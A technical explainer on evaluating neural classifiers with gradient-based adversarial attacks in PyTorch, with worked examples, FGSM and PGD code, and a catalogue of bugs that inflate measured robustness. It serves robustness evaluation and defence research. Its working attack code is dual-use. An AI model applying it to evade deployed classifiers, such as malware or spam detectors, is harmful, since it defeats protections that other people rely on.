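# Gradient-based adversarial attacks in PyTorch and the security evaluation of neural classifiers

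## What does a gradient-based attack do, and what does it measure?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually by very little, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) shows a photograph of a whale that a network labels correctly, but labels "turtle" after a faint change to the pixels. A gradient-based attack finds such changes by using the model's derivatives to work out which small alteration of the input does most to push the model towards a wrong answer. PyTorch, an open-source library for building neural networks, computes those derivatives automatically, so anyone who can run a model in PyTorch can usually attack it too. Researchers run these attacks to estimate how often an attacker with stated powers could fool the model.

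### The input gradient

A classifier takes an input x, such as the pixel values of an image, and produces one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, z₁(x) to z_C(x) for C classes, and the predicted class is the one with the highest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one, which users read as probabilities:

p_c(x) = exp(z_c(x)) / Σ_j exp(z_j(x))

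If the true class is y, the cross-entropy loss is −log p_y(x). The loss is near zero when the model puts almost all its probability on the right class, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

Training and attacking both differentiate this loss. During training, the optimiser keeps the data fixed and moves the weights against the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and differentiates with respect to the input instead. The resulting input gradient has one number per pixel, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if only that pixel got brighter. The attacker moves the input along this gradient to raise the loss.

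### What the attacker may do

A claim that a classifier is robust has no definite meaning without a statement of what the classifier is robust against. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019), a guide to testing defences, calls this statement the threat model, which specifies the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

An attack may aim for any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). Targeted attacks are harder, so robustness to untargeted attacks is a stronger claim. However, an untargeted attack's success can be trivial. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with many closely related classes, it may only mean that the model mistook a German shepherd for a Doberman. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) therefore used targeted attacks on ImageNet in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*.

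A white-box attacker has the model and its weights, while a black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs. Computing an input gradient directly requires white-box access. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming this access by default, following the principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows how it works.

Capability usually means a limit on the size of the perturbation δ, the difference between the altered input and the original. The limit is the perturbation budget, written ε, and its meaning depends on how one measures size:

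- L0 counts the features that changed at all.
- L1 adds up the absolute changes.
- L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance.
- L-infinity is the largest change to any single feature.

An L-infinity budget of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every pixel of an 8-bit image by up to eight brightness levels. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, associates L2 and L-infinity attacks on images with a slight blur over the whole picture, and L1 attacks with scattered specks like salt and pepper. The altered image must also remain valid. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) writes this as a box constraint, 0 ≤ x_i + δ_i ≤ 1 for every pixel i.

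Researchers use norms to limit perturbations because they are convenient, but real attackers don't keep to these limits. Someone hiding malware cares whether the program still runs, not how many bytes have changed. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm-bounded threat models are "highly limited". They defend them by arguing that a classifier that fails against a norm-bounded attacker will almost certainly fail against a more realistic one, though a classifier that withstands the norm-bounded attacker may still fail against the realistic one.

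### A linear classifier by hand

An attack on a linear model can be computed entirely by hand. Suppose the model computes a margin m(x) = w·x + b and predicts class 1 when m is positive and class 0 when it is negative. Let w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −0.5, and let the input x = (0.6, 0.4, 0.5) belong to class 1. Then m = 1.2 − 0.4 + 0.25 − 0.5 = 0.55, so the model classifies x correctly.

A perturbation δ changes the margin by 2δ₁ − δ₂ + 0.5δ₃. Under an L-infinity budget, the attacker may move each feature by up to ε. Lowering the first and third features by ε and raising the second by ε reduces the margin the most, by (2 + 1 + 0.5)ε = 3.5ε. The margin reaches zero at ε = 0.55/3.5 ≈ 0.157, so no permitted change can flip the label when ε is smaller than that. At ε = 0.16, the altered input is (0.44, 0.56, 0.34), its margin is −0.01, and the label flips.

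Other norms lead to other perturbations of the same input:

| Budget measured in | Largest fall in m per unit of budget | Label flips just past | Perturbation at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5 | 0.157 | (−0.157, +0.157, −0.157) |
| L2 | √(4 + 1 + 0.25) = 2.291 | 0.240 | (−0.210, +0.105, −0.052) |
| L1 | 2 | 0.275 | (−0.275, 0, 0) |

The L2 attacker moves straight towards the boundary, changing each feature in proportion to its weight. The L1 attacker changes only the feature with the largest weight. The L0 attacker also needs to change only one feature.

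The input gradient gives the same L-infinity attack. If the two classes have logits 0 and m, the probability of class 1 is 0.634, the loss is 0.455, and the input gradient is −0.366·w, or (−0.73, 0.37, −0.18). Its signs match the directions in which the attacker moved each input. The gradient with respect to the weights is −0.366·x, or (−0.22, −0.15, −0.18), which is useful for training but doesn't show how to change the input.

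Of the eight ways to move all three features by exactly 0.16, only one flips the label. With n features there are 2ⁿ such combinations, so guessing becomes impractical as n grows, but a single gradient calculation still finds the right one. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that if the weights have average magnitude a, the attack shifts the score by ε·a·n, which grows with n even though no feature moves by more than ε. They tested the attack on a logistic regression model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.25, the error rate rose to 99%.

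### Why a deep network offers only a local version

The gradient of a linear margin is w everywhere, and this is why one step settled the matter. In a deep network the gradient changes from point to point. Near x one can still write

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ∇L(x)·δ

and apply the same reasoning to the approximation, which gives δ = ε·sign(∇L(x)). This is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues. For logistic regression it is exact. For a deep network it is the best answer to a simplified problem, and the simplification gets worse as δ grows.

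Ignoring the box constraint, a large enough step in the right direction always fools a linear model, but even a very large step may not fool a deep network. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that on some datasets the one-step method could not fool the network on every input, even at very large ε. The attack can fail because the loss rises at first along the chosen direction and then falls, or because the gradient at the starting point is almost zero even though a decision boundary is close by.

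The usual remedy is to take a step, compute a new gradient and repeat. DeepFool does this by treating the network as linear around the current point, moving to where that linear model would change its label, and repeating until the network's actual label changes. On LeNet, a small image network, trained on the MNIST handwritten digits, its perturbations averaged 0.2 of the image's L2 length, against 1.0 for the one-step sign method. Part of that gap arises because the comparison uses L2, while the sign method builds its perturbations for L-infinity. DeepFool is also greedy and isn't guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation. The 0.157 in the hand-worked example was a property of the classifier, but the corresponding figure for a deep network is the size of the smallest perturbation anyone has found so far.

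### Robust accuracy and the security evaluation curve

A fixed-budget attack raises the loss as much as it can within ε, while a minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. In the example above, a fixed-budget attack fails at ε = 0.1, leaving a margin of 0.20, and succeeds at ε = 0.2. A minimum-norm attack finds a perturbation of size 0.157. Biggio and Roli prefer the fixed-budget form for security work because a real attacker has no reason to stop just past the boundary, where slightly adjusting the threshold would defeat the attack.

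Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. Suppose a model labels 950 of 1,000 images correctly, and an attack with a given budget makes it misclassify 600 of those. Its robust accuracy at that budget is 350/1,000, or 35%. *AttackBench*, a 2025 benchmark of attacks by Cinà, Rony and colleagues, defines the attack success rate as the remainder, here 65%, which includes the 50 images the model got wrong before the attack. Papers differ on whether to count those. Leaving them out gives 600/950, or 63%, so readers comparing success rates across papers have to check which definition each one uses.

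Robust accuracy at a single value of ε can mislead, so evaluators plot it over a range of ε as a security evaluation curve. The curve starts at the ordinary test accuracy, where ε is zero, and falls as ε grows. Two models' curves may cross. Biggio and Roli sketch a hypothetical pair in which the classifier with the better ordinary accuracy has its accuracy collapse at a smaller ε.

The idea comes from Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), whose *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* defines security evaluation as a what-if analysis: before deployment, the designer specifies an adversary, simulates the attack and measures how far performance drops. Ordinary testing assumes that future data will resemble past data, but an adversary has every reason to make it differ. In one case, they trained eight linear spam filters on 10,000 emails, using two learning algorithms with four vocabulary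 sizes each, and tested them on the next 10,000. The simulated spammer knew every weight and could insert or disguise up to a fixed number of words per message. The best attack can then be computed exactly, as in the hand-worked example. The spammer goes through the words in order of weight, largest first regardless of sign, and flips each one that helps until reaching the limit. Without an attack, the eight filters performed almost alike. Under attack, all their scores fell to zero after 30 to 50 changed words, depending on the filter.

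### Where the attacks came from

Biggio and Roli trace research on adversarial attacks to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen word changes could get spam past a linear filter. Many then hoped that nonlinear models would be safer. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov attacked their own nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files, and their most aggressive strategy got only 0.025% of the files past it. They attributed this to the detector's nonlinear transformation, which they thought was too hard to invert.

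An attacker who has the gradient doesn't need to invert the classifier. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, started from a malicious file, moved its features step by step down the gradient of the detector's score, and brought them back within the budget whenever a step exceeded it. The features were keyword counts, and the attacker could only add keywords because deleting content from a PDF tends to corrupt it. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to get past a linear detector. The attack kept adding the keyword with the largest weight until its count reached the limit, as the L1 attacker does in the table above.

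Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reached a similar result while trying to understand what deep networks learn, rather than to address a security problem. They searched for the smallest L2 change that would make a network assign a chosen label, and found one for every sample they tried on every network they studied. They named the altered inputs adversarial examples. On MNIST, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but left accuracy at 51%, while adversarial changes of about 0.06 reduced it to zero.

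### Why a measured robust accuracy is an upper bound

Šrndić and Laskov's figure of 0.025% was an accurate report of what their attack achieved, but it was badly wrong as a measure of the detector's security, for a reason that applies to every evaluation of this kind. Athalye and colleagues note that breaking a defence takes only one working attack, whereas the defender must show that no attack can work.

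Let R(ε) be the true robust accuracy, the share of test inputs for which every permitted change leaves the label correct. An attack tries only some of the permitted changes, so the inputs it fails to break include all those counted in R(ε) and possibly others that an untried change would break. The accuracy measured under the attack is therefore at least R(ε), and a better attack can only lower it.

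A successful attack is easy to check. The evaluator runs the altered input through the real model and confirms that the label is wrong and the change is within the budget. This check doesn't depend on how the attacker found the input, so a faulty gradient can make an attack miss a weakness but can't produce a false success. An attack can fail for many reasons even when the model isn't robust, such as too few steps, a poor step size, a bug or a flat region of the loss.

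In an early case, from the PDF experiments, neural networks at first seemed far more robust than the other detectors. Biggio, Corona and colleagues attributed this to flat regions in the networks' scores, where the gradient was so close to zero that the attack could not begin for many files. When they added a term to the objective that drew the search towards typical legitimate files, the same networks became much easier to evade under the same budgets.

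Robust accuracy can be greatly overestimated even when it is measured with a respected attack. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) labels all its robust accuracies as upper bounds. On one MNIST model, its attack lowered the bound by more than 22 percentage points compared with projected gradient descent, a standard method that takes many small gradient steps and moves the input back inside the perturbation budget whenever a step takes it outside.

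Running several attacks helps if the evaluator combines the results properly. Suppose two attacks each fool a model on half the test set, and the halves do not overlap. Listed separately, each attack gives 50% robust accuracy, but an attacker who can use both breaks every input. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, therefore recommends taking the worst case for each input before averaging. This gives a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy, while a lower bound requires a proof that no permitted change to an input fools the model.

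## How is a gradient attack written in PyTorch?

Getting the input gradient from PyTorch takes two small changes to ordinary training code, and the rest of an attack is a few lines of arithmetic. Making sure the gradient is correct is harder, because several common mistakes produce a wrong, incomplete or zero gradient without raising an error.

### How autograd returns an input gradient

PyTorch holds data in tensors, which are arrays of numbers. As a model runs, PyTorch's differentiation engine, autograd, records each operation in a graph. PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics* describes the input tensors as the leaves of this graph and the outputs as its roots. To compute a gradient, autograd works back from the roots to the leaves, multiplying derivatives by the chain rule. Some operations save values for this backward pass. For example, squaring x saves x, because the derivative is 2x. Autograd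 builds a new graph on every forward pass, so an attack with 40 steps differentiates 40 graphs. This also means that a model whose Python code contains loops or branches needs no special treatment.

Each tensor has a flag called `requires_grad`, which is on by default for a model's weights and off for other tensors, including images. Autograd records an operation only if at least one of its inputs has the flag on. If the attacker forgets to turn it on for the image, the model still runs and autograd still records a graph because of the weights, but that graph has no path back to the image.

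Once the flag is set, there are two ways to get the gradient. `loss.backward()` adds a gradient to the `.grad` field of every leaf that requires one, including all the weights. `torch.autograd.grad(loss, x)` returns the gradient for x alone and leaves every `.grad` field unchanged, according to PyTorch's *torch.autograd.grad* reference page. Because `backward()` adds to any existing gradient, an attack that reuses the same input tensor without clearing its `.grad` uses the sum of two gradients in its second step. Gradients also accumulate for the weights, so an attack that runs in the middle of training will distort the next weight update unless the programmer clears them.

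If `x` had no influence on the loss, `torch.autograd.grad` raises an error by default, while `backward()` leaves `x.grad` empty. With `allow_unused=True`, `torch.autograd.grad` returns `None` instead of raising the error. With `materialize_grads=True`, it returns zeros, which look the same as the gradient of a flat loss.

Attacks usually run on many images at once. If the model processes each image in a batch independently, the loss on one image doesn't depend on the other images, so the code can sum the losses and differentiate once to get each image's gradient.

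### What autograd does where no derivative exists

Many networks use functions with corners. The most common is the ReLU, max(0, t), which has slope 0 for negative t, slope 1 for positive t and no derivative at zero. PyTorch lists six rules for such cases and applies them in order:

1. If the derivative exists at the point, use it.
2. If the function is convex nearby, use the subgradient of smallest norm. (A subgradient is the slope of a line that touches the function at that point and stays below it.)
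3. If the function is concave nearby, do the same with the sign reversed.
4. If the function has a value there, extend the gradient by continuity. The result may be infinite, as for the square root at 0, and if several values are possible PyTorch picks one arbitrarily.
5. If the function has no value there, as for the logarithm of −1, the gradient is arbitrary and is usually NaN ("not a number").
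6. If the function is not deterministic, the backward pass raises an error.

For the ReLU at zero, any slope from 0 to 1 is a subgradient, so the second rule gives 0. When the two arguments of `torch.maximum` are equal, the same rule gives each a gradient of 0.5, as a PyTorch forum thread, *Gradient of `maximum` and `minimum` functions*, explains. Autograd doesn't check for convexity. Developers write these choices by hand into each operation's formula, as another thread, *What is the gradient of relu(x) = max(0, x)*, confirms.

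The gradient at a corner can depend on how the program is written. The expression t + relu(−t) equals relu(t) for every t, but at t = 0 autograd returns 1 for the longer form and 0 for the shorter. Purdue University's *Automatic Differentiation Can Produce Wrong Gradients* notes that such inputs form a set of measure zero, so a randomly chosen input will almost never be one of them.

Rounding hinders attacks far more, even though it falls under the first rule. A rounded value is constant between jumps, so its derivative exists and equals zero almost everywhere. Autograd correctly returns this zero, which gives the attacker no useful information.

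### The fast gradient sign method

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) maximises the first-order approximation of the loss from the previous section. If g is the input gradient at x, a perturbation δ changes the approximate loss by g·δ, the sum of g_i δ_i over all features. Under an L-infinity budget, each δ_i can independently take any value between −ε and ε, so the attacker can maximise each term separately. The largest possible value of g_i δ_i is ε|g_i|, reached when δ_i = ε·sign(g_i). This perturbation raises the approximate loss by ε(|g₁| + … + |g_n|), or ε times the L1 norm of the gradient.

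Under an L2 budget, a large change to one feature leaves less of the budget for the others. The product g·δ is largest when δ points along g, so the best step is δ = ε·g/‖g‖₂, with a predicted rise in loss of ε‖g‖₂. For a targeted attack, the code computes the loss for the class the attacker wants and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

In code, FGSM is short:

```python
import torch
import torch.nn.functional as F

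def fgsm(model, x, y, eps):
    x = x.detach().clone().requires_grad_(True)
    loss = F.cross_entropy(model(x), y, reduction="sum")
    grad, = torch.autograd.grad(loss, x)
    return (x + eps * grad.sign()).clamp(0, 1).detach()
```

Here `x` holds a batch of images with pixel values between 0 and 1, `y` holds the true labels, and the model returns logits. The final `clamp` enforces the box constraint.

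*Adversarial Example Generation* (Inkawhich, 2018; last updated January 2025), PyTorch's own tutorial on the method, attacks a small MNIST network one image at a time. It uses `backward()` and clears the weight gradients before each call. With no attack, the network labels 99.12% of the 10,000 test images correctly. This falls to 87.43% at ε = 0.1, 48.59% at 0.2 and 14.11% at 0.3. According to the tutorial's commentary, accuracy reaches the level of random guessing (10% for ten digits) between ε = 0.25 and 0.3, but it never gets that low in the printed results.

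### Projected gradient descent, line by line

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the L-infinity version of projected gradient descent (PGD) as

x^(t+1) = Π( x^(t) + α·sign(∇L(x^(t))) )

where α is the step size and Π moves a point to the nearest one within the budget. FGSM is the special case of a single step of size ε from the original input. The name says "descent" because the method descends on the negative of the loss.

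```python
def l2_norm(v):                 # one length per image, shaped to divide v
    return v.flatten(1).norm(dim=1).view(-1, *[1] * (v.dim() - 1))

def project(x_adv, x, eps, norm):
    delta = x_adv - x
    if norm == "linf":
        delta = delta.clamp(-eps, eps)
    else:
        delta = delta * (eps / l2_norm(delta).clamp(min=1e-12)).clamp(max=1)
    return (x + delta).clamp(0, 1)

def pgd(model, x, y, eps, alpha, steps, norm="linf"):
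    model.eval()
    noise = torch.empty_like(x).uniform_(-eps, eps)
    x_adv = project(x + noise, x, eps, norm)
    best = x.clone()
    best_loss = torch.full(y.shape, -1.0, dtype=x.dtype, device=x.device)
    best_fooled = torch.zeros_like(y, dtype=torch.bool)

    for i in range(steps + 1):
        x_adv = x_adv.detach().requires_grad_(True)
        logits = model(x_adv)
        loss = F.cross_entropy(logits, y, reduction="none")

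        with torch.no_grad():
            fooled = logits.argmax(dim=1) != y
            better = (fooled & ~best_fooled) | (
                (fooled == best_fooled) & (loss > best_loss))
            best[better] = x_adv[better]
            best_loss[better] = loss[better]
            best_fooled |= fooled
        if i == steps:
            return best

        grad, = torch.autograd.grad(loss.sum(), x_adv)
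        if norm == "linf":
            step = grad.sign()
        else:
            step = grad / l2_norm(grad).clamp(min=1e-12)
        x_adv = project(x_adv + alpha * step, x, eps, norm)
```

The `noise` line gives the attack a **random start** by moving every pixel by a random amount within the budget before the first gradient is computed. If the loss is flat at the original image, the attack may then start somewhere more useful. An attacker can also run PGD several times from different starts. Mądry and colleagues did this 100,000 times for each of five images from MNIST and from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The runs ended at points far apart but with very similar losses. They took this as evidence that gradient methods rarely miss a point with much higher loss, though they conceded that isolated ones could exist.

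Autograd records the operations that produce the updated image at each attack step, so that image isn't a leaf tensor. `detach()` returns a tensor with the same values but no connection to the old graph, and `requires_grad_(True)` makes autograd track it as a new leaf. Without these calls, `backward()` doesn't store a gradient on the updated image, because autograd fills `.grad` only for leaves.

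Taking the sign of the gradient or dividing it by its L2 norm discards its size and keeps a direction, so α alone determines how far each step moves the image. The constant `1e-12` prevents division by zero. Changing α or replacing cross-entropy with another loss can change the result a great deal, but the structure of the loop stays the same.

`project` measures the perturbation from the original `x`, not from the previous step, because small steps could otherwise add up to a change larger than ε. For L-infinity, it clips each feature's perturbation to [−ε, ε]. For L2, it multiplies the whole perturbation by min(1, ε/‖δ‖₂), which limits its length without changing its direction. For example, with δ = (0.3, −0.1, 0.05) and ε = 0.2, the L-infinity projection gives (0.2, −0.1, 0.05). The L2 length of δ is 0.320, so the L2 projection multiplies δ by 0.625 and gives (0.187, −0.062, 0.031).

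The last line of `project` keeps the pixels valid by clipping the image to the range from 0 to 1. Because the original pixels lie in that range, clipping never moves a pixel further from its original value, so the result stays within the budget under either norm.

The code stores the best point found so far for each image, because the loss doesn't always rise from one step to the next and an attack may pass through an adversarial example and leave it again. It ranks any point the model misclassifies above any it classifies correctly, and uses the loss only to break ties. Loss alone isn't enough because a correctly classified point can have a higher loss than a misclassified one. For example, if the first of three classes is the true one, probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 give the right answer at a loss of 0.92, while 0.45, 0.55 and 0 give a wrong answer at a loss of only 0.80.

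Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, found that the PGD implementations in four popular attack libraries got this last step wrong, returning the final point even when an earlier one had succeeded. When they re-ran the original evaluation of a defence whose loss changes erratically from point to point, the attack found and then discarded an adversarial example for 23% of the test samples.

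### Both attacks on the three-feature example

The linear classifier from the previous section makes a good test, because the right answer is known. The margin starts at 0.55.

```python
class Toy(torch.nn.Module):
    def forward(self, x):
        m = x @ torch.tensor([2.0, -1.0, 0.5]) - 0.5
        return torch.stack([torch.zeros_like(m), m], dim=1)

x, y = torch.tensor([[0.6, 0.4, 0.5]]), torch.tensor([1])
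for eps in (0.1, 0.2):
    for x_adv in (fgsm(Toy(), x, y, eps),
                  pgd(Toy(), x, y, eps, alpha=eps / 4, steps=10)):
        print(eps, Toy()(x_adv)[0, 1].item())
```

At ε = 0.1, both attacks return (0.5, 0.5, 0.4), where the margin is 0.20 and the label holds. At ε = 0.2, both return (0.4, 0.6, 0.3), where the margin is −0.15 and the label flips. FGSM gets there in one step. PGD takes a few more because it first has to undo its random start, as in this run with ε = 0.2 and α = 0.05:

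| Steps taken | Perturbation | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random start) | (+0.10, −0.06, +0.02) | 0.820 |
| 1 | (+0.05, −0.01, −0.03) | 0.645 |
| 2 | (0.00, +0.04, −0.08) | 0.470 |
| 3 | (−0.05, +0.09, −0.13) | 0.295 |
| 4 | (−0.10, +0.14, −0.18) | 0.120 |
| 5 | (−0.15, +0.19, −0.20) | −0.040 |
| 6 | (−0.20, +0.20, −0.20) | −0.150 |

The projection first acts at step 5, where the third feature would otherwise have moved by 0.23. After step 6 every feature is at its limit, and further steps change nothing. A random start can be as far as 2ε from the best corner, so PGD needs up to 2ε/α steps, here eight, to cross the allowed region.

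At ε = 0.2, the first-order formula predicts a loss of 0.71, but the true loss is 0.77. The formula still gives the right direction for this model, because the loss always rises as the margin falls.

With `norm="l2"` and the same ε of 0.2, the margin falls only to 0.092, and the label doesn't flip.

### Dropout and batch normalisation in training mode

Some layers behave differently in training mode. Dropout switches off a random set of units on each forward pass, and batch normalisation rescales values using the mean and spread of the current batch instead of stored averages. A new PyTorch model is in training mode until someone calls `model.eval()`.

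If dropout stays on, each gradient is computed on a different random subnetwork, so the attack's steps partly cancel out. If batch normalisation stays in training mode, an image's logits depend on the other images in its batch. The gradient of the summed loss with respect to one image then includes that image's effect on the other images' losses, and an adversarial image may stop working when tested in a different batch. Each forward pass also updates the stored averages, so the attack gradually changes the model being evaluated.

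Calling `eval()` during an attack doesn't turn gradients off, though programmers sometimes avoid it because they think it does. PyTorch's notes on disabling gradients mention it only because people confuse evaluation mode with the modes that disable them.

Calling `eval()` may not be enough if the model itself has a bug. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) presents a library that runs 18 quick checks on a PyTorch model with a single batch. One check replaces the first image in the batch with a copy of the second and tests whether the outputs for the other images change, which they should not do in evaluation mode. The version of the image classifier GCViT in the popular model library timm fails this check because its predictions depend on the other images in the batch. Another check runs the model twice on the same input and reports any difference in the outputs, which would reveal active dropout.

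### Input normalisation outside the model

Most image pipelines subtract a mean from each pixel and divide by a standard deviation before the image reaches the network. If this happens in the data loader, the attack receives normalised values, and ε is no longer in units of pixel brightness.

For MNIST, the usual standard deviation is 0.3081, so an attacker who sets ε = 0.3 on normalised images changes the original pixels by at most 0.3 × 0.3081 = 0.092. Inkawhich reports 14% accuracy at a true budget of 0.3, while interpolating between the tutorial's figures for 0.05 and 0.1 gives about 89% at 0.092. The gradient's direction is correct, but the attack covers less than a third of the permitted distance, so a fragile network looks robust. For CIFAR-10, with standard deviations of about 0.2, a nominal budget of eight brightness levels shrinks to about 1.6.

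Clipping normalised images to the range from 0 to 1 is also a mistake. Normalised MNIST pixels run from about −0.42 to 2.82, so this clipping turns a white stroke into a grey of 0.44 in pixel units. The change far exceeds the perturbation budget, and the attack may appear to succeed because of it. Measuring the final perturbation in pixel units reveals both mistakes.

Published values of ε also depend on how the images were scaled. Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.007 in their best-known example, an attack on the GoogLeNet network. They explain that this is the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet converts it to real numbers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same step is about 0.004.

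The tutorial normalises images in the data loader, so its attack code has to convert each image back to pixel units, add the step, clip, and normalise again. The gradient is still taken with respect to the normalised image. This doesn't affect a sign step, because dividing by a positive standard deviation doesn't change the gradient's sign. It would slightly change the direction of an L2 attack on colour images, because each colour channel has its own standard deviation. It is safer to put normalisation inside the model, so that the attack works only on pixel values and autograd handles the conversion. Kim (2020), in *Torchattacks*, tells users of that attack library to add a normalisation layer for this reason, and SecML-Torch's *Targeted vs. Untargeted PGD attacks* passes the normalisation to a wrapper around the network.

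### Softmax applied twice

PyTorch's `cross_entropy` function expects logits and applies the softmax itself. If the model ends in a softmax, the function applies a second one to the model's outputs, which all lie between 0 and 1. With ten classes, the loss can then only range from 1.46 to 2.46.

The doubled softmax's effect on the gradient depends on the attacker's goal. If a two-class model has a margin of 10, it gives the true class a probability of 0.99995. In an untargeted attack, the correct loss then has a slope of 0.000045 with respect to the margin, and the doubled softmax about halves it, which would hardly affect a sign step. In a targeted attack, the correct loss has a slope of almost 1, because the target class is so improbable. The doubled softmax reduces that slope to 0.000066, about 15,000 times smaller.

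With more classes, the direction of the gradient also gets worse. When a ten-class model is nearly certain of the true class, the faulty gradient pushes up every other class in proportion to its current probability. A class about eight times as probable as the target gets as strong a push as the target, so the attack drifts towards whichever misclassification is easiest.

Some mismatches between a network's output and its loss function are harmless. The network in PyTorch's tutorial ends in `log_softmax`, which it correctly pairs with `nll_loss`. Passing the same output to `cross_entropy` would give the same answer, because `cross_entropy` applies `log_softmax` again, and this doesn't change the logarithms of probabilities that sum to one.

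Even a single softmax can weaken an attack when the model is extremely confident. Pintor and colleagues re-tested defensive distillation, a training method that pushes softmax outputs close to 0 or 1. PGD on the usual loss left robust accuracy at 95%, while an attack on the logits reduced it to 1%. Floating-point rounding is part of the problem. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) shows that standard implementations round the gradient of the top logit to zero once that logit is far above the rest.

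### A detach or no_grad block inside the model

`torch.no_grad()` stops autograd from recording operations, and programmers use it to save memory when they only need predictions. If it surrounds the whole model, the attack fails with an error, which is easy to fix. If it surrounds only part of the model, or if the code calls `detach()` on an intermediate value, `torch.autograd.grad` raises an error only when the input has no other route to the output. Otherwise, it returns a gradient that omits everything passing through the blocked route.

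Suppose the three-feature classifier applied `x.detach()` to the second feature. Its predictions would be the same, but the gradient for that feature would be zero. At ε = 0.2, FGSM would change only the first and third features. The margin would fall by 0.5 instead of 0.7, to 0.05, so the label would not change even though the classifier is no more robust than before.

Code for a gradient attack often starts from training code that freezes part of a network by running it under `no_grad`. PyTorch recommends setting `requires_grad_(False)` on the frozen weights instead, which keeps them fixed and lets the gradient pass through to the input.

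Autograd raises an error if code overwrites a value that the backward pass needs, but it can't detect that a `detach()` was a mistake. A programmer can check for that with `gradcheck`, which PyTorch's *Automatic differentiation package* (2016) describes as a comparison of autograd's gradients with small finite differences. In the example above, a small change to the second feature changes the loss, but autograd computes a gradient of zero, so the check correctly fails. Gwardys points out that the sum of a model's softmax outputs is a poor scalar output for such tests because it is always one, which makes every gradient zero. He uses a random weighted sum of the outputs instead.

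### Rounding and argmax in preprocessing

Some models round their inputs, for instance to imitate 8-bit storage or to defend against attacks. `torch.round` passes back only zero gradients, so FGSM returns the original image and PGD returns its random start, which is no better than a random guess. `gradcheck` doesn't detect the problem, because a tiny change to the input leaves the rounded value unchanged and the numerical and analytical gradients are both zero.

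`argmax` returns the position of the largest value as an integer, and autograd differentiates only floating-point and complex numbers, so no gradient passes through it. If a model uses `argmax` to choose a category and then looks up a value for that category, the gradient can't flow back through the choice. PyTorch raises an error if the loss depends on the input only through that choice. Otherwise, the attack runs using only the gradient from the remaining paths.

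*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) shows how much one such line can affect measured robustness. SABRE, a defence published at a leading security conference, cleans up an image before classifying it. In one release of its code, this step began by rounding the image's pixel values to a few levels. The rounding made the gradient exactly zero, so PGD made no progress and the defence appeared to have 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Carlini removed the rounding line while running the attack, restored it to test the resulting images, and measured 0% robust accuracy.

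An earlier release tried to make rounding differentiable but gave the gradient the wrong sign. Its code subtracted (1 + c)·x from x, where c is a small constant, and then added whole numbers to get the rounded value. This leaves a −c·x term, so the function slopes slightly downward between jumps, although rounded values should increase with x. A sign step uses only the direction of the slope, not its size, so the attack moved away from the adversarial examples. The usual remedy is to keep the true rounding in the forward pass and substitute a more useful derivative in the backward pass.

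### Averaging the loss over a batch

By default, `cross_entropy` averages the loss over the batch, which divides every image's gradient by the number of images. This scaling cancels out in a sign step or an L2-normalised step. If the code adds the raw gradient, α·g, the step shrinks as the batch grows, so the measured robustness depends on the batch size as well as on the model.

On the three-feature example with α = 0.05, a raw gradient step lowers the margin by about 0.096. When the loss is averaged over a batch of 100, the same step lowers it by only about 0.001, and ten steps take the margin from 0.55 to 0.54. Summing the losses removes the dependence on batch size, but raw steps are still tiny wherever the model is confident. Pintor and colleagues examined a defence that its developers had evaluated using PGD without the sign. Its robust accuracy was 77% in that evaluation, but fell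 to 1% with the sign restored and twice as many steps.

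## Which loss, step size and search make an attack stronger?

A correctly implemented attack can still miss adversarial examples that a better-designed one would find. PGD needs a loss to maximize and a step size, and a poor choice of either can make a fragile model look robust. PGD also limits the size of the change in advance, so finding the smallest change that fools a model needs a different kind of search.

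### Three losses on the same logits

The attacker wants a wrong label, but the label changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so attacks climb a smoother function instead. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which in terms of the logits is

CE = −z_y + log Σ_j exp(z_j)

The input gradient of the cross-entropy loss is (p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i∇z_i. A step along this gradient lowers the true class's logit and raises each other class's logit in proportion to that class's probability.

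The Carlini-Wagner (CW) loss, named after the two researchers behind *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, uses only the two logits that decide the label:

CW = max_{i≠y} z_i − z_y

This is positive exactly when the model is wrong. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, divide it by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, z_π1 and z_π3, and call the result the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

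DLR = (max_{i≠y} z_i − z_y) / (z_π1 − z_π3)

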